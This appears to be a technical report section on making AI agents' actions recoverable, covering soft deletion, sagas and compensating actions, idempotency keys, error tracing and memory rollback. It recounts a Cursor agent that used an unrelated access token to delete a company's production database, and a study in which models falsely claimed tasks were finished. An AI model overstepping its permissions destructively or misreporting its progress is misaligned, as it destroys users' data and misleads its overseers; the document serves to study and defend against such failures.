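| Deleted rows reappear | Less likely, because each projection leaves them out once for all its queries; a new projection can still get this wrong |
| A returning customer's email address conflicts with the old record | Unchanged |
| Orders are lost or wrongly restored with the customer | Avoidable, if the event lists every order it affected |
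| Storage keeps growing | The projections stay small, but the log grows faster |
| Nobody has tried the restoration | Unchanged |
| The deadline passes unnoticed | No deadline for data stored in the log; unchanged for data stored elsewhere |

The last row matters for large items such as files and volumes. An event that records a volume's deletion does not contain the database stored on that volume, so recovery depends on what the hosting company has kept.

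### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, kept its database on a Railway volume. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, found mismatched credentials during a routine task in the company's test environment. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume. According to PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the production database with one call.

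Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the API, which deleted the volume immediately. The deletion also cascaded to the backups, which then looked unavailable in the dashboard. Crane concluded that they were gone, which matched a sentence in Railway's documentation: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." PocketOS reverted to a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

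The data still existed. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" of customers' data whether or not they set up their own, and that it recovered the whole database. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). But Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later he still did not know whether recovery was possible. By the time the data came back, PocketOS's customers were working with the old copy, so restoring the data also meant dealing with the changes they had made since.

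Another customer had run into the same gap 11 days before PocketOS. On 13 April, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgres volume lost* that they had two volumes and had used the API to delete the wrong one, which held a production database. They asked whether Railway had a snapshot or backup. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The reply did not mention disaster backups, and the public thread ends without a recovery. A company may have a copy, but a customer can't count on it unless the company has promised to restore it.

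Railway changed the API within a week of the PocketOS deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API would also stay in storage for 48 hours, and Abdelwahab adds that the company now delays deleting backups too. This would have let PocketOS restore its volume, though its customers would still have had no service until someone did so. The restoration link is emailed to the account's administrators, so for an agent that can't read their inbox, the deletion is R3 rather than R1 in Waghmare and Sufi's classes.

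Later reports show that people can misunderstand delayed deletion. In July, a developer who had deleted a test database by mistake tried to attach its volume to another service. The command reported success and listed the volume as "Ready", but the developer could not open any files and lost the data. The reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) explained that volumes are effectively frozen during the 48 hours and that the right way to restore them was to use the emailed link.

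In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, the user egartei5 describes attaching a deleted production volume to a new service, which brought the website back. Railway was still going to delete the volume on 12 August unless someone used the link, but the user noticed the date and asked about it in time. An agent that took the working website as proof of recovery would have reported success and then lost the database.

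The wording of a success message can also mislead. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon deleted a volume and the tool reported that it was deleted, but the volume stayed in the list. The user took this for a fault and repeated the deletion several times. An agent might look for a more forceful way to delete the volume.

The 48-hour grace period also covers only the deletion of a volume, and data on a volume can be lost in other ways. In May, after replacing a database volume, muckenhammer-create (2026) learned in *Production Data Loss* that the grace period would not help if the replacement had wiped the volume instead of deleting it. The same month, a command run inside a database destroyed all the main tables of a children's education business. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the owner, docrocket-mad, asked for the same help as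 PocketOS and was told that the volume was intact and that Railway could not roll back commands run inside it.

### Checking that a soft deletion is recoverable

Trial runs in a copy of the system, as for the R1 labels, will reveal most of these problems beforehand.

| Check | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| Delete a record by every route open to the agent, including the API and direct database commands | Every route leaves something to restore |
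| Use every report, export and background job while the record is deleted | None of them shows the record or acts on it |
| Register the same email address again, then restore the old record | Staff can choose between the two records |
| Restore the record from the account that would have to do it in an emergency | It works without help from anyone else |
| Compare the restored record and its dependents with a copy made beforehand | Nothing is missing, and nothing deleted earlier has come back |
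| Wait until the original deletion date has passed | The restored data is still there |
| Delete and restore several hundred records at once | The shop can afford to wait that long |
| Try to delete the backups with the agent's credentials | The system refuses |

The developer should also find out who is notified of each deletion and compare the delay before permanent removal with the longest time that person might be away. The agent's tool should state the deadline in its reply. Amazon's cloud service already shows when each volume was deleted and when it will be permanently removed, according to AWS's *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin*. A reply such as "hidden now, permanently removed on Sunday at 18:00, restore with entry 6131" would show the agent that the deletion had worked and how to reverse it.

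A test result holds only until the system changes. Atlassian planned quarterly recovery exercises of increasing size, using fake sites. A small shop could repeat the checks whenever a programmer adds a table that refers to customers, because the existing restoration code won't cover the new table.

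## Reversing the steps of a task that fails partway

Restoring an archived customer record reverses a single action, but many tasks need several actions at different companies. When a late one fails, the earlier ones have already taken effect. If an agent pays for a flight and a hotel but then can't rent a car, the traveller has two bookings and no way to reach the hotel, even though the agent may have done nothing wrong.

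A transaction in a single database undoes a task that fails partway by restoring the original data, but no database holds both an airline's seats and a hotel's rooms. Even within one database, a transaction that runs for hours can keep shorter ones waiting.

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, so that other work can run in between instead of waiting. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran. Engineers now also use sagas for tasks whose steps run at separate companies.

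Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted the method to groups of AI agents. They pair each step *T*ᵢ with a compensating action *C*ᵢ and write the saga as

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, *C*ₙ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs the compensating actions from *C*ⱼ₋₁ back to *C*₁. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the hotel gives a discount to the airline's passengers, for example, cancelling the flight first could make the hotel charge the full price.

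### A trip without a car

Suppose an agent has to book a flight for $420, a hotel for $300 and a car for $150. The car company has no cars left.

| Step | What happens | Traveller's total cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₁: book the flight | The airline charges $420 | $420 |
| *T*₂: book the hotel | The hotel charges $300 | $720 |
| *T*₃: book the car | The company refuses | $720 |
| *C*₂: cancel the hotel | The hotel refunds $300 | $420 |
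| *C*₁: cancel the flight | The airline refunds $360 and keeps a $60 fee | $60 |

Neither cancellation counts as a restoration under Waghmare and Sufi's definition, because outside companies have already acted on both bookings. The hotel's refund covers its full charge, and the airline's covers all but the $60. The traveller may wait days for the money and will see four entries on a card statement. If the fare has gone up since, booking the same flight again will cost more.

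Another difference from a database transaction is that others can see each effect until the compensation runs (Heisterberg, Schirmer and colleagues, *AtomicFaaS*, 2026). If the agent booked the hotel's last room, the hotel may have turned away another guest in the meantime.

The order of the steps affects the cost. If the agent had tried to book the car first, the refusal would have cost nothing. An agent that can choose the order should look up the cancellation fees beforehand and leave the step with the highest fee until last.

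### Finding the right cancellation

The runtime, which is the software that runs an agent and passes on its tool calls, needs a record of which tool reverses each step and what inputs to give it. To cancel a flight, for example, it needs the confirmation number from the airline's reply, which the log should store as the result of the booking.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for supplying the missing knowledge of how to reverse an action. A developer can list pairs of actions and reversals in advance. If the list has no match, a language model writes the reversal. The tool's name may not be enough to get the reversal right. The paper's example is a tool that deletes Slack messages and takes the number of messages as an input. With the wrong number, it would delete other people's messages too.

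For databases and files, GoEX can test a model's reversal beforehand by running the action and the reversal in an isolated container and comparing the contents before and after. But a model also writes the test, and for a database it makes up a small version of the data, so the same misunderstanding could affect both the reversal and the test. Where a developer needs a guarantee, GoEX can instead keep a database transaction open until the user accepts the result, or keep versions of files in Git. Patil and colleagues did not measure how often the reversals work.

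*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool's developer name another tool that undoes its action. It adds a field for this, `x-compensation-tool`, to the Model Context Protocol's tool descriptions. For a flight-booking tool, the field would contain `cancel_flight`, another tool on the same server. The protocol's four hints don't include this information, and the developer has to write it only once for all agents that use the tool.

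The field gives only a name, so a model still has to work out that the confirmation number from the booking goes into the cancellation, unless the agent's developer specifies this in the runtime's settings. The field also has no place for the fee or the cancellation deadline, which the travel agent needs before it books.

### Robust Agent Compensation

RAC is an add-on for existing agent software. It records the start, result and any error of each tool call in a transaction log. When a call fails, it goes through these steps:

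1. If the error looks temporary, RAC waits and tries the call again.
2. If that doesn't work, a model looks for another tool that could do the same job, such as a second car company's.
3. If no alternative works, RAC reconstructs the order of the earlier calls from the log and runs their compensating actions, latest first.
4. RAC adds a report of the failure and the cancellations to the agent's context, and the agent continues from there.

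The agent doesn't have to plan the rollback, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake. In an example from the paper, an agent has to change a flight and a hotel and then charge a change fee. If the hotel change fails, RAC reverses the flight change, and the agent can see from the report that it should not charge the fee.

Step 3 always reverses everything. If a task has booked hotels in five cities and the sixth is full, RAC cancels all five, even if the traveller would have been happy to visit only those five. Chang and Geng's design records which steps depend on which, so it can reverse only the affected ones. Perera and colleagues leave partial rollback to future work.

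They compared RAC with an ordinary agent, the same agent with recovery instructions, and SagaLLM, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, an agent succeeds if it either completes the task or properly declines it and leaves no unwanted effects.

| Company | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
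| Shop | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecoms | 45% | Not reported | 100% | 99% |

SagaLLM and RAC look equally good here, but the paper also reports that SagaLLM completed 2% of the tasks for the telecoms company, while RAC completed 99%. RAC used more computation on these tasks, at 176,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) compared with SagaLLM's 100,000.

REALM-Bench is a set of planning problems by Geng and Chang. On five of them, RAC used 9,000 to 33,000 tokens and SagaLLM used 52,000 to 250,000. Nearly every run succeeded, including all 15 by the ordinary agent, so these problems are a better test of token use than of recovery.

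Perera and colleagues then wrote three harder problems, with failures that the agent's instructions did not mention. In one, the group booking, the agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking always fails and the agent must then cancel the other two. The researchers ran each problem three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash and three times with the stronger GPT-5.4.

| Problem and model | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
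|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdown, Gemini | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Temporary breakdown, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Permanent breakdown, Gemini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Permanent breakdown, GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Group booking, Gemini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Group booking, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

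With GPT-5.4, no method solved the group booking, the closest of the three tasks to a real saga. Perera and colleagues attribute the weaker results to hallucinations, but three runs per model are too few to conclude that the stronger model is worse. If two of the six runs succeeded at random, there would be a 40% chance that both successes came from the same model. The paper's tables also give inconsistent results for RAC with Gemini on one REALM-Bench problem, with three successes out of three in one place and one out of three in another.

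The comparison with SagaLLM needs similar caution. SagaLLM's published code failed when Perera and colleagues ran it, and its developers didn't reply when they wrote. They filled in a missing phase from the SagaLLM paper's description and changed the prompts, so some of SagaLLM's poor results may come from these repairs. Three of RAC's four developers work at WSO2, the company that publishes it, so they had an interest in the outcome.

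Still, one of their observations probably doesn't depend on the repairs. SagaLLM plans the whole task in advance, so an unforeseen failure can force it to plan again. Without limits on planning, it made ten new plans for the permanent breakdown, used five million tokens and ran 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped. A runtime should limit the number of compensating actions as well as the number of attempts, since every real cancellation could carry a fee.

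### Tools with no known reversal

If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a print command, which has no opposite. An error message every time an agent used it would disrupt ordinary work. They add that no compensation system can reverse an irreversible effect.

A system can at least report such an effect. Suppose the shop's agent cancels an order, emails the customer to say so, and then fails to issue the refund. RAC would reinstate the order. It would find no tool that unsends an email and would count the email as harmless. The customer would get a parcel after being told that the order was cancelled, and the rollback report would not mention the problem.

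The shop can avoid this by using the recovery classes it already assigned. A tool in R0 needs no reversal. For every other tool, the shop should name a compensating action, such as sending a correction email, or state that none exists. The runtime can then list the remaining effects for a person.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, take a stricter approach, for agents that repair faults in cloud systems. STRATUS refuses any action it can't undo or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It groups up to 20 commands into one attempted repair and measures the system's condition before and after with a severity score:

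*μ* = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × failed machines

The weights *w* are positive numbers. If the repair doesn't raise the score, STRATUS keeps it. Otherwise, STRATUS undoes the commands in reverse order. In one example, the score rises from 12 to 18 while the agent takes a machine out of service, then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, a faulty software image raises the score from 15 to 30, and the rollback returns it to 15. As long as every undo works exactly and only one agent makes changes at a time, no attempt can leave the score higher than it was before the attempt.

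Being able to undo a failed repair also helped the agent find a better one. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 test problems when it could undo a failed repair and try again, three when it could retry without undoing, and two when it could try only once. Failed repairs made the system harder to fix, so further attempts helped little unless the agent could start from the original fault. Undoing and retrying took an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 for a single attempt.

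STRATUS can be this strict because cloud platforms keep a description of their intended state, and restoring an earlier description restores much of the system. The shop can't refuse every action that lacks an exact undo, because its agent needs to send emails.

AtomicFaaS suits the shop's situation better, although Heisterberg and colleagues built it for short cloud programs, not agents. A separate component logs each outside call before forwarding it. If the program fails, another component reads the log and makes the reversing calls, using a shared catalogue that lists the reversal for each kind of call. AtomicFaaS delays calls such as a confirmation email until the program has succeeded, as long as the program doesn't need the reply. The agent runtime Atomix also holds back irreversible effects. If a call can be neither reversed nor delayed, AtomicFaaS sends it and reports it for a person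 to resolve if the program then fails.

Heisterberg and colleagues tested this on a trip booking with simulated companies. They made each step fail in turn, by having the company refuse or by stopping the program during a call. They also wrote an ordinary saga by hand, which made the program 66% longer. When a company refused a call, the handwritten saga reversed the earlier steps but couldn't take back an email it had sent. When the program stopped, the saga reversed nothing, because its cancellation code stopped too. AtomicFaaS left no effects behind in any test.

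It added about a millisecond per call. On a heavily loaded machine with fast outside services, it cut throughput from 500 requests a second to 300, but a shop with one agent would not notice the difference. The separation is still worth copying there, because the program that runs the cancellations keeps running when the agent crashes.

All of these results come from simulations or test systems. A November review, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), found only one study with production evidence on agent applications, not counting agents that operate cloud systems.

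### When nobody knows whether a step happened

In the example so far, the car company clearly refused the booking. Often, though, an agent gets no answer. It sends the booking and the request times out after 30 seconds, which could mean any of three things. Both obvious responses can do harm.

| What happened to the request | If the agent books again | If the agent cancels the trip |
|---|---|---|
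| It never arrived | One car, as planned | The traveller pays the $60 fee for a trip that a second attempt would have saved |
| The company booked the car, but its reply got lost | Two cars, for $300 | The traveller pays the $60 fee and loses a complete trip, and may keep the car |
| The company is still processing it | Two cars, once the first booking goes through | The company finds no car to cancel, then books one for a trip that no longer exists |

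In the second row, the traveller may be left with the car because the confirmation number needed to cancel it was in the lost reply. Likewise, if the program crashes during a call and the reversal needs a number from the reply, AtomicFaaS can only report the call, not reverse it. RAC's published procedure retries calls after errors that look temporary without first checking whether the original call took effect, so a time-out could leave the traveller with two cars.

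The retry is safe if the request carries an idempotency key, an identifier that ensures the request takes effect only once even if it is repeated. The runtime creates and logs the key before the first attempt, then sends the same key with every retry. When the car company accepts a booking, it stores the key with the booking. If another request arrives with that key, the company doesn't book a second car. The runtime can therefore retry in any of the three cases and end up with one car.

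This works only if the company supports such keys. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe further limits in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*. Keys can expire, and a retry after that can make a second booking. The reply to a repeated request may also describe the result of the first request, even if somebody has since cancelled the car.

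The tool program should create the keys, not the model. A model that repeats a call might invent a new key, and the company would treat the repeated call as a new request. The model might also reuse an old key for a new request, such as one for a second car for a colleague, and the company would ignore it.

If the company doesn't support keys, the agent can ask whether a booking exists. It can rely on a "yes", but a "no" might only mean that the request is still in progress or the company's records are slow to update. The agent therefore has to wait long enough to rule out both. If the company guarantees that it processes every request within ten minutes and shows the result at once, the agent can wait ten minutes, ask again and rebook the car if there is still no booking.

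Zhu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a procedure. The runtime keeps a set *B* of all the situations that fit what it has seen. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the new set is

*B*′ = { *f*(*s*, *a*) : *s* ∈ *B*, obs(*s*, *a*) = *o* }

Here *f*(*s*, *a*) is the situation that results from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and obs(*s*, *a*) is what the runtime would then observe. The update removes from *B* any situation that would have produced a different observation. After the car company's time-out, *B* has three members: "never arrived", "booked" and "in progress". If an up-to-date query immediately returns "no booking", the update removes "booked" but not "in progress". If the query returns the same answer after ten minutes, only "never arrived" remains.

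The runtime allows an action only if it would add no violation, such as a duplicate booking, in any situation that is still possible. Even if there is a 95% chance that the first request never arrived, the runtime won't send a second one without a key. It uses probabilities only to choose among the allowed actions.

In simulations of 37 cases, a planner that looked several steps ahead completed 28 safely, as did simple rules such as checking first and then waiting. The planner used 188 units of simulated fees, compared with 192 for one set of rules, but it took 9.5 seconds of computing time in total, compared with 0.14 for those rules. An agent that stopped at the first sign of trouble completed two. In one of the cases that none of them completed, the company had no way to check a booking, and the right response is to hand the problem to a person.

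Zhu and colleagues then had two small language models choose the actions in 29 of the cases, which gave 58 runs for each way of prompting them. The models completed nine runs when given only the evidence and 30 when also given the planner's advice. A program checked every proposal and blocked the unsafe ones, 317 without the advice and 123 with it. The models also wrongly claimed that they had finished, 218 times without the advice and 76 times with it.

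These results suggest putting the rules for time-outs in the tool program rather than leaving them to the model. They don't show that the shop needs a planner, because nobody tested the models with advice from the simple rules, which had done just as well on their own. The simulation also gave the runtime a full list of each request's possible outcomes. No car company publishes such a list, and if the true situation is missing from it, the runtime may approve a harmful action.

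### When a cancellation fails

A compensating action is another call to an outside company, so it can fail or time out too. If the hotel doesn't answer the cancellation request, the outcome is unknown, as it was with the car. The runtime should treat the cancellation as pending and, if the hotel accepts idempotency keys, retry it with the same key.

When repeated attempts fail, the runtime must decide whether to continue with the other cancellations. RAC's published procedure stops the rollback at the first compensating action that fails and reports an error. Since it cancels the hotel before the flight, a failed hotel cancellation would leave the flight booked too. AtomicFaaS retries a failed reversal and then reports it to a person. It is probably better to skip only the steps that depend on the failed one. The flight doesn't depend on the hotel, so the runtime should still cancel the flight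 before the fee rises.

The runtime should then give the problem to a person, with enough information to act on. "Rollback failed" would force that person to call all three companies. Zhu and colleagues list what a useful report should contain, and for the trip it might look like this:

| What the report contains | Example |
|---|---|
| Requests made | Flight, hotel and car bookings, and two cancellations, with their log numbers |
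| Known effects | The car company refused; the airline cancelled the flight and kept $60 |
| Still uncertain | Whether the hotel received the cancellation sent at 14:10 |
| Still to do | Cancel the hotel, or confirm that it is cancelled, and recover $300 |
| Permitted next actions | Check the booking; repeat the cancellation with the same key, which expires at 14:10 tomorrow |
| Already used | Three attempts to cancel the hotel |

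The report should also include the hotel's deadline for free cancellation, because a person who reads it on Monday can't use an offer that ended on Saturday.

The record that a call's result is unknown has to survive a restart. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that never simply repeats a call whose result is unknown after a crash, and that can mark the task as needing attention. The trip should stay marked as needing attention until someone checks with the hotel and logs the answer.

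## Correcting an error after other work has been built on it

A travel-booking agent that can't rent a car cancels its other bookings within minutes, before anyone relies on them. But many mistakes are found days later, after customers have placed orders, employees have edited the same records, and other programs have copied the data. Going back to the state before the mistake would erase all of that. A correction therefore has to remove the mistake's effect and preserve later work, meaning the legitimate changes that people or other agents have made since.

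### Undoing an edit when others have made changes

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file. The simplest restores the whole saved original. A guarded version does this only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file. It identifies which lines the agent changed and which someone changed afterwards, then reverses only the agent's changes. If both changed the same line, it leaves the file as it is for a person to resolve.

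They tried each method on four variants of the file, which differed in their characters and line endings.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Recovered the original, 4 of 4 | Recovered the original, 4 of 4 | Recovered the original, 4 of 4 |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erased the later edit, 4 of 4 | Left the file for a person, 4 of 4 | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one, 4 of 4 |
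| Someone edited the same line | Erased the later edit, 4 of 4 | Left the file for a person, 4 of 4 | Left the file for a person, 4 of 4 |

The guard never lost anyone's work, but in a busy shop it would pass almost every correction to a person. The merge passes a correction to a person only when edits overlap, but it compares only the text, not its meaning. Suppose the agent wrongly changes the return period from 30 days to 60, and a colleague then writes in the next paragraph that "the 60 days also apply to gifts". The merge would restore the 30-day period but leave the colleague's sentence, which would then contradict it.

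Waghmare and Sufi also ran 16 scenarios with Git and SQLite, a small database program, using two sets of sample text for each. Both sets gave the same results.

| What happened | Attempted correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a commit in Git, then a colleague made another | Take back the latest commit | The colleague's commit left the branch and the agent's stayed |
| The agent made a commit while a merge of two branches was pending | Take back the commit | The files came back, but Git's record of the pending merge did not |
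| The agent created a table, then someone added a row | Delete the table | The new row disappeared |
| The agent created a table, then someone added a row | Delete the table only if nobody has used it | The table and the row stayed |
| The agent changed one row, then someone changed another | Write the old value back if the agent's value is still there | The agent's change disappeared and the other stayed |
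| The agent changed a row, then someone changed the same row | Write the old value back if the agent's value is still there | The later value stayed |

After the table was removed, the database exactly matched its state before the agent acted. A test that only compares the two states would count this as a perfect recovery, even though someone's data had been lost.

The first Git failure happened because the command undid whichever commit was latest. Git's revert command, which Waghmare and Sufi did not test, adds a new commit that cancels a specified earlier one, much as a bookkeeper corrects an error by adding a new entry.

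The shop's reversing tool can use a condition like the one in the last two rows, but it should check the version number instead of the value. If the agent changed an address to 41 Elm Road as version 8, the tool should restore 14 Elm Road only while version 8 is current. Suppose an employee has since phoned the customer, confirmed 41 Elm Road and recorded it as version 9. The value is the same, but restoring 14 Elm Road would now be a mistake.

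These experiments used small made-up files and databases, so they don't show how often recovery works in practice. The later changes also came one at a time, and nobody edited anything between a guard's check and the restoration that followed. In a real system, someone might make an edit in that interval, so the tool should check the version and write the correction in a single database transaction.

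### Tracing what depended on the mistake

A guard protects the record that the agent changed, but other records may have copied the error. Correcting these takes five steps:

1. Find the bad event, and search for others like it.
2. Trace everything that depended on it.
3. For each dependent, decide whether to recompute it, correct it or leave it.
4. Append the correction records.
5. Tell the people who acted on the wrong information.

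For step 2, *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) follows recorded links from each mistake to whatever used it, then to whatever used that, and so on. It doesn't treat an event as affected just because it came after a mistake, since most later events are unrelated to it. If *F* is the set of mistakes, the possibly affected set *A*₀ contains everything these links can reach from *F*.

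Some of *A*₀ may still be right. If the agent noted a customer's address from a faulty record and also from the customer's own letter, the letter alone justifies keeping the address. Wang and colleagues keep a conclusion if at least one of its sources lies outside both *F* and *A*₀. This rule is lenient, because the remaining source may support only part of the conclusion. It would keep a travel plan with a destination and a budget even if the remaining source mentioned only the destination. The shop should check each part of a conclusion separately.

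Tracing will miss a dependent if its link is missing, and false links create unnecessary work. *Rollback traceability*, one of the five properties that *Always-On Agents* recommends, requires every action to include a reference to the records that justified it. The shop's website also needs to store, with each order, the number of the price record it used.

Ordinary software should do the tracing. In *NAQD Env*, Abouzahra (2026) gave three small open models a list of planned actions, the conditions each action depended on, and news that some of those conditions no longer held. The models had to suspend the affected actions and continue with the rest. Under every prompt, they suspended at most 6% of the actions they should have. Newer and larger models may do much better, but a simple program can follow a list of links exactly. People and models are more useful in step 3, which requires judging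 what each dependent needs.

### A wrong price, three orders and a tax report

Suppose the shop gives its agent a ninth tool, for changing prices, and logs every change. A helmet costs $64. On 28 March the supplier raises its price, and an employee asks the agent to charge $69, but the agent enters $96. On 4 April another employee puts the helmet on sale for $60. On 8 April a customer complains about having paid $96.

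Restoring the state before the mistake would set the price to $64, which has been out of date since 28 March, and would also end the sale. Instead, the shop traces what depended on the $96. The amounts exclude tax for simplicity.

| Dependent | What happened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1, 29 March | The customer paid $96 and kept the helmet | Correct it by refunding $27 |
| Order 2, 30 March | The customer paid $96 and later returned the helmet | Leave it |
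| Refund for order 2, 2 April | The agent paid back $96 | Leave it, because it matches what the customer paid |
| Order 3, 3 April | The customer ordered at $96, but the shop won't charge the card until it ships the helmet on 9 April | Recompute the total as $69 |
| Tax report for March, filed on 6 April | It lists $192 of helmet sales | Leave it as filed and ask the accountant where to report the $27 |

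A program that refunded $27 for every order at the wrong price would overpay the second customer by $27. The refund resulted from the mistake, but its amount was right.

The figure in the tax report is also true, since two customers did pay $96 each in March. The $27 refund in April lowers the price of order 1 and, depending on the tax rules, may belong in the April report or in an amended one for March. If the customers had paid $69 each and the log had wrongly recorded $96, the report would be false and the shop would have to amend it.

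The shop then appends a corrected price, a refund request for order 1 and a new total for order 3. Each entry includes the number of the event that it corrects or that made it necessary. A person approves the refund because it exceeds the agent's $20 limit. The shop writes to the first and third customers and tells the accountant. It can't write to people who saw the $96 and decided not to buy, because they left no order to trace.

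### The two dates of a correction

The log entry for the corrected price should include both the period when the price applied, 28 March to 4 April, and the date someone recorded it, 8 April, as should the entry for any event logged late. Database designers call such records bitemporal. Su, Zuo and colleagues note in *ChronoMem* (2026) that some agent memory systems already keep them.

| Price | When it applies | When the shop recorded it |
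|---|---|---|
| $64 | From 1 January | 1 January |
| $96 | From 28 March | 28 March |
| $60 | From 4 April | 4 April |
| $69, correcting the $96 | From 28 March until 4 April | 8 April |

To find the price for day *d* as the shop knew it on day *r*, a program ignores everything recorded after *r*. From the remaining records that apply on *d*, it picks the one recorded last. The price for 29 March is $96 as known on 6 April and $69 as known on 8 April. Customers paid the first price, and the tax report was based on it. The shop uses the second to calculate the refund.

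The correction needs an end date as well as a start date. Without one, the $69 price would also apply on 8 April and, as the latest record, would override the $60 sale price. The correction would then end the sale, which is the kind of damage the shop is trying to avoid.

These records hold the price the shop meant to charge. Each order separately stores what the customer paid, so correcting a price never changes an old payment.

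### Rewinding and replaying an email server

The shop could trace its mistake because it knew which event was wrong. Sometimes nobody knows which data are damaged, for instance after a faulty program has run for days. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email server that can recover from such damage. An administrator rewinds everything on the server, including the operating system, to a snapshot from before the problem, then repairs the fault. The system then replays what users have done since the snapshot.

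The replay works because the log holds users' requests rather than the results. Suppose someone sets up a spam filter wrongly and it throws away good messages. Replaying a log of results would discard them again, but the log of requests contains the original deliveries, so the repaired filter can let the messages through. Brown and Patterson put the logging program in front of the mail server, where it could record a request before the faulty software handled it. They also gave each message and folder a permanent identifier, because the mail protocol's message numbers change when messages come and go, and a replayed "delete message 12" could remove the wrong one.

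A repair can change things that users have already seen. The system keeps a hash of what it showed each user and compares it with the replayed version. If a message that a user had read is now missing or different, the system puts an explanation in that user's mailbox. It ignores changes to content that no user had seen, because the repair was usually meant to make those changes.

Users may also have acted on what they saw. If someone deleted a message after reading it, and the repair changes its contents, they may no longer want it deleted. The system can cancel the deletion during the replay and let the user decide. It typically cancels only actions that destroy or overwrite something, so that a long chain of dependent actions doesn't leave the user with too many decisions. Similarly, the customer in the shop's order 2 may have returned the helmet because it seemed expensive, and might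 want to know that it costs less.

If the server mistakenly rejected a message and notified the sender, the replay does not deliver it, because the sender may already have phoned the recipient instead. To leave time for a repair, the system sends a provisional notice at once and typically waits four hours before sending the final one.

With 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took nearly ten minutes. The system replayed 8.8 actions a second, while users produced at most 6.7, so half an hour of peak traffic would take about 23 minutes to replay. Brown and Patterson estimated that a 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of the log. They had not yet tested whether the system helped human administrators.

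For one wrong price, tracing is quicker and disturbs fewer people. A full replay makes sense if a bug in the tool program has damaged thousands of records. The shop should then replay the requests the tool program received, rather than the customers' conversations, because the agent might respond differently the second time. It also has to keep the replay from resending old payments and emails.

### Correcting the agent's own memory

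Many agents keep notes between conversations. If the shop's agent has noted that the helmet costs $96, it may keep quoting that price after the shop corrects the catalogue.

ChronoMem, the system that Su and colleagues built, lets a user undo changes to an agent's memory in plain language. Each time the agent writes to its memory, ChronoMem saves a snapshot of the whole memory and a short description of the change. When the user asks to go back to before some event, the system searches the descriptions twice, once by keyword and once by meaning, and adds up the scores:

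score(*v*) = 1/(*k*₀ + keyword rank of *v*) + 1/(*k*₀ + meaning rank of *v*)

The constant *k*₀ is commonly 60. With that value, a version ranked second in both searches scores 0.0323, while one ranked first and fourth scores 0.0320. Another model then reorders the highest-scoring candidates, and ChronoMem restores the top one.

On LoCoMo, a set of long conversations, it chose the right version for 20.5% of requests, compared with 12.0% without the final reordering. The right version was among its top five for 38.9%. On a second benchmark, it chose correctly for 33.4% according to the paper's results table, but 39.4% according to the text.

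Su and colleagues also tested whether agents could answer questions as if the later conversations had never happened. With ChronoMem, three small models scored between 31.3 and 38.5 out of 100 on LoCoMo, compared with 13.5 to 20.6 when they were given the full history and told to ignore the later part. Removing the later information worked better than asking the models to ignore it. But ChronoMem usually picks the wrong version, so it should show the user its choice before restoring it.

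ChronoMem also deletes all versions after the one it restores. If a customer has given the agent a new phone number since the mistake, the number disappears too. The system could avoid this by saving a new version that leaves out only the wrong fact and whatever depended on it.

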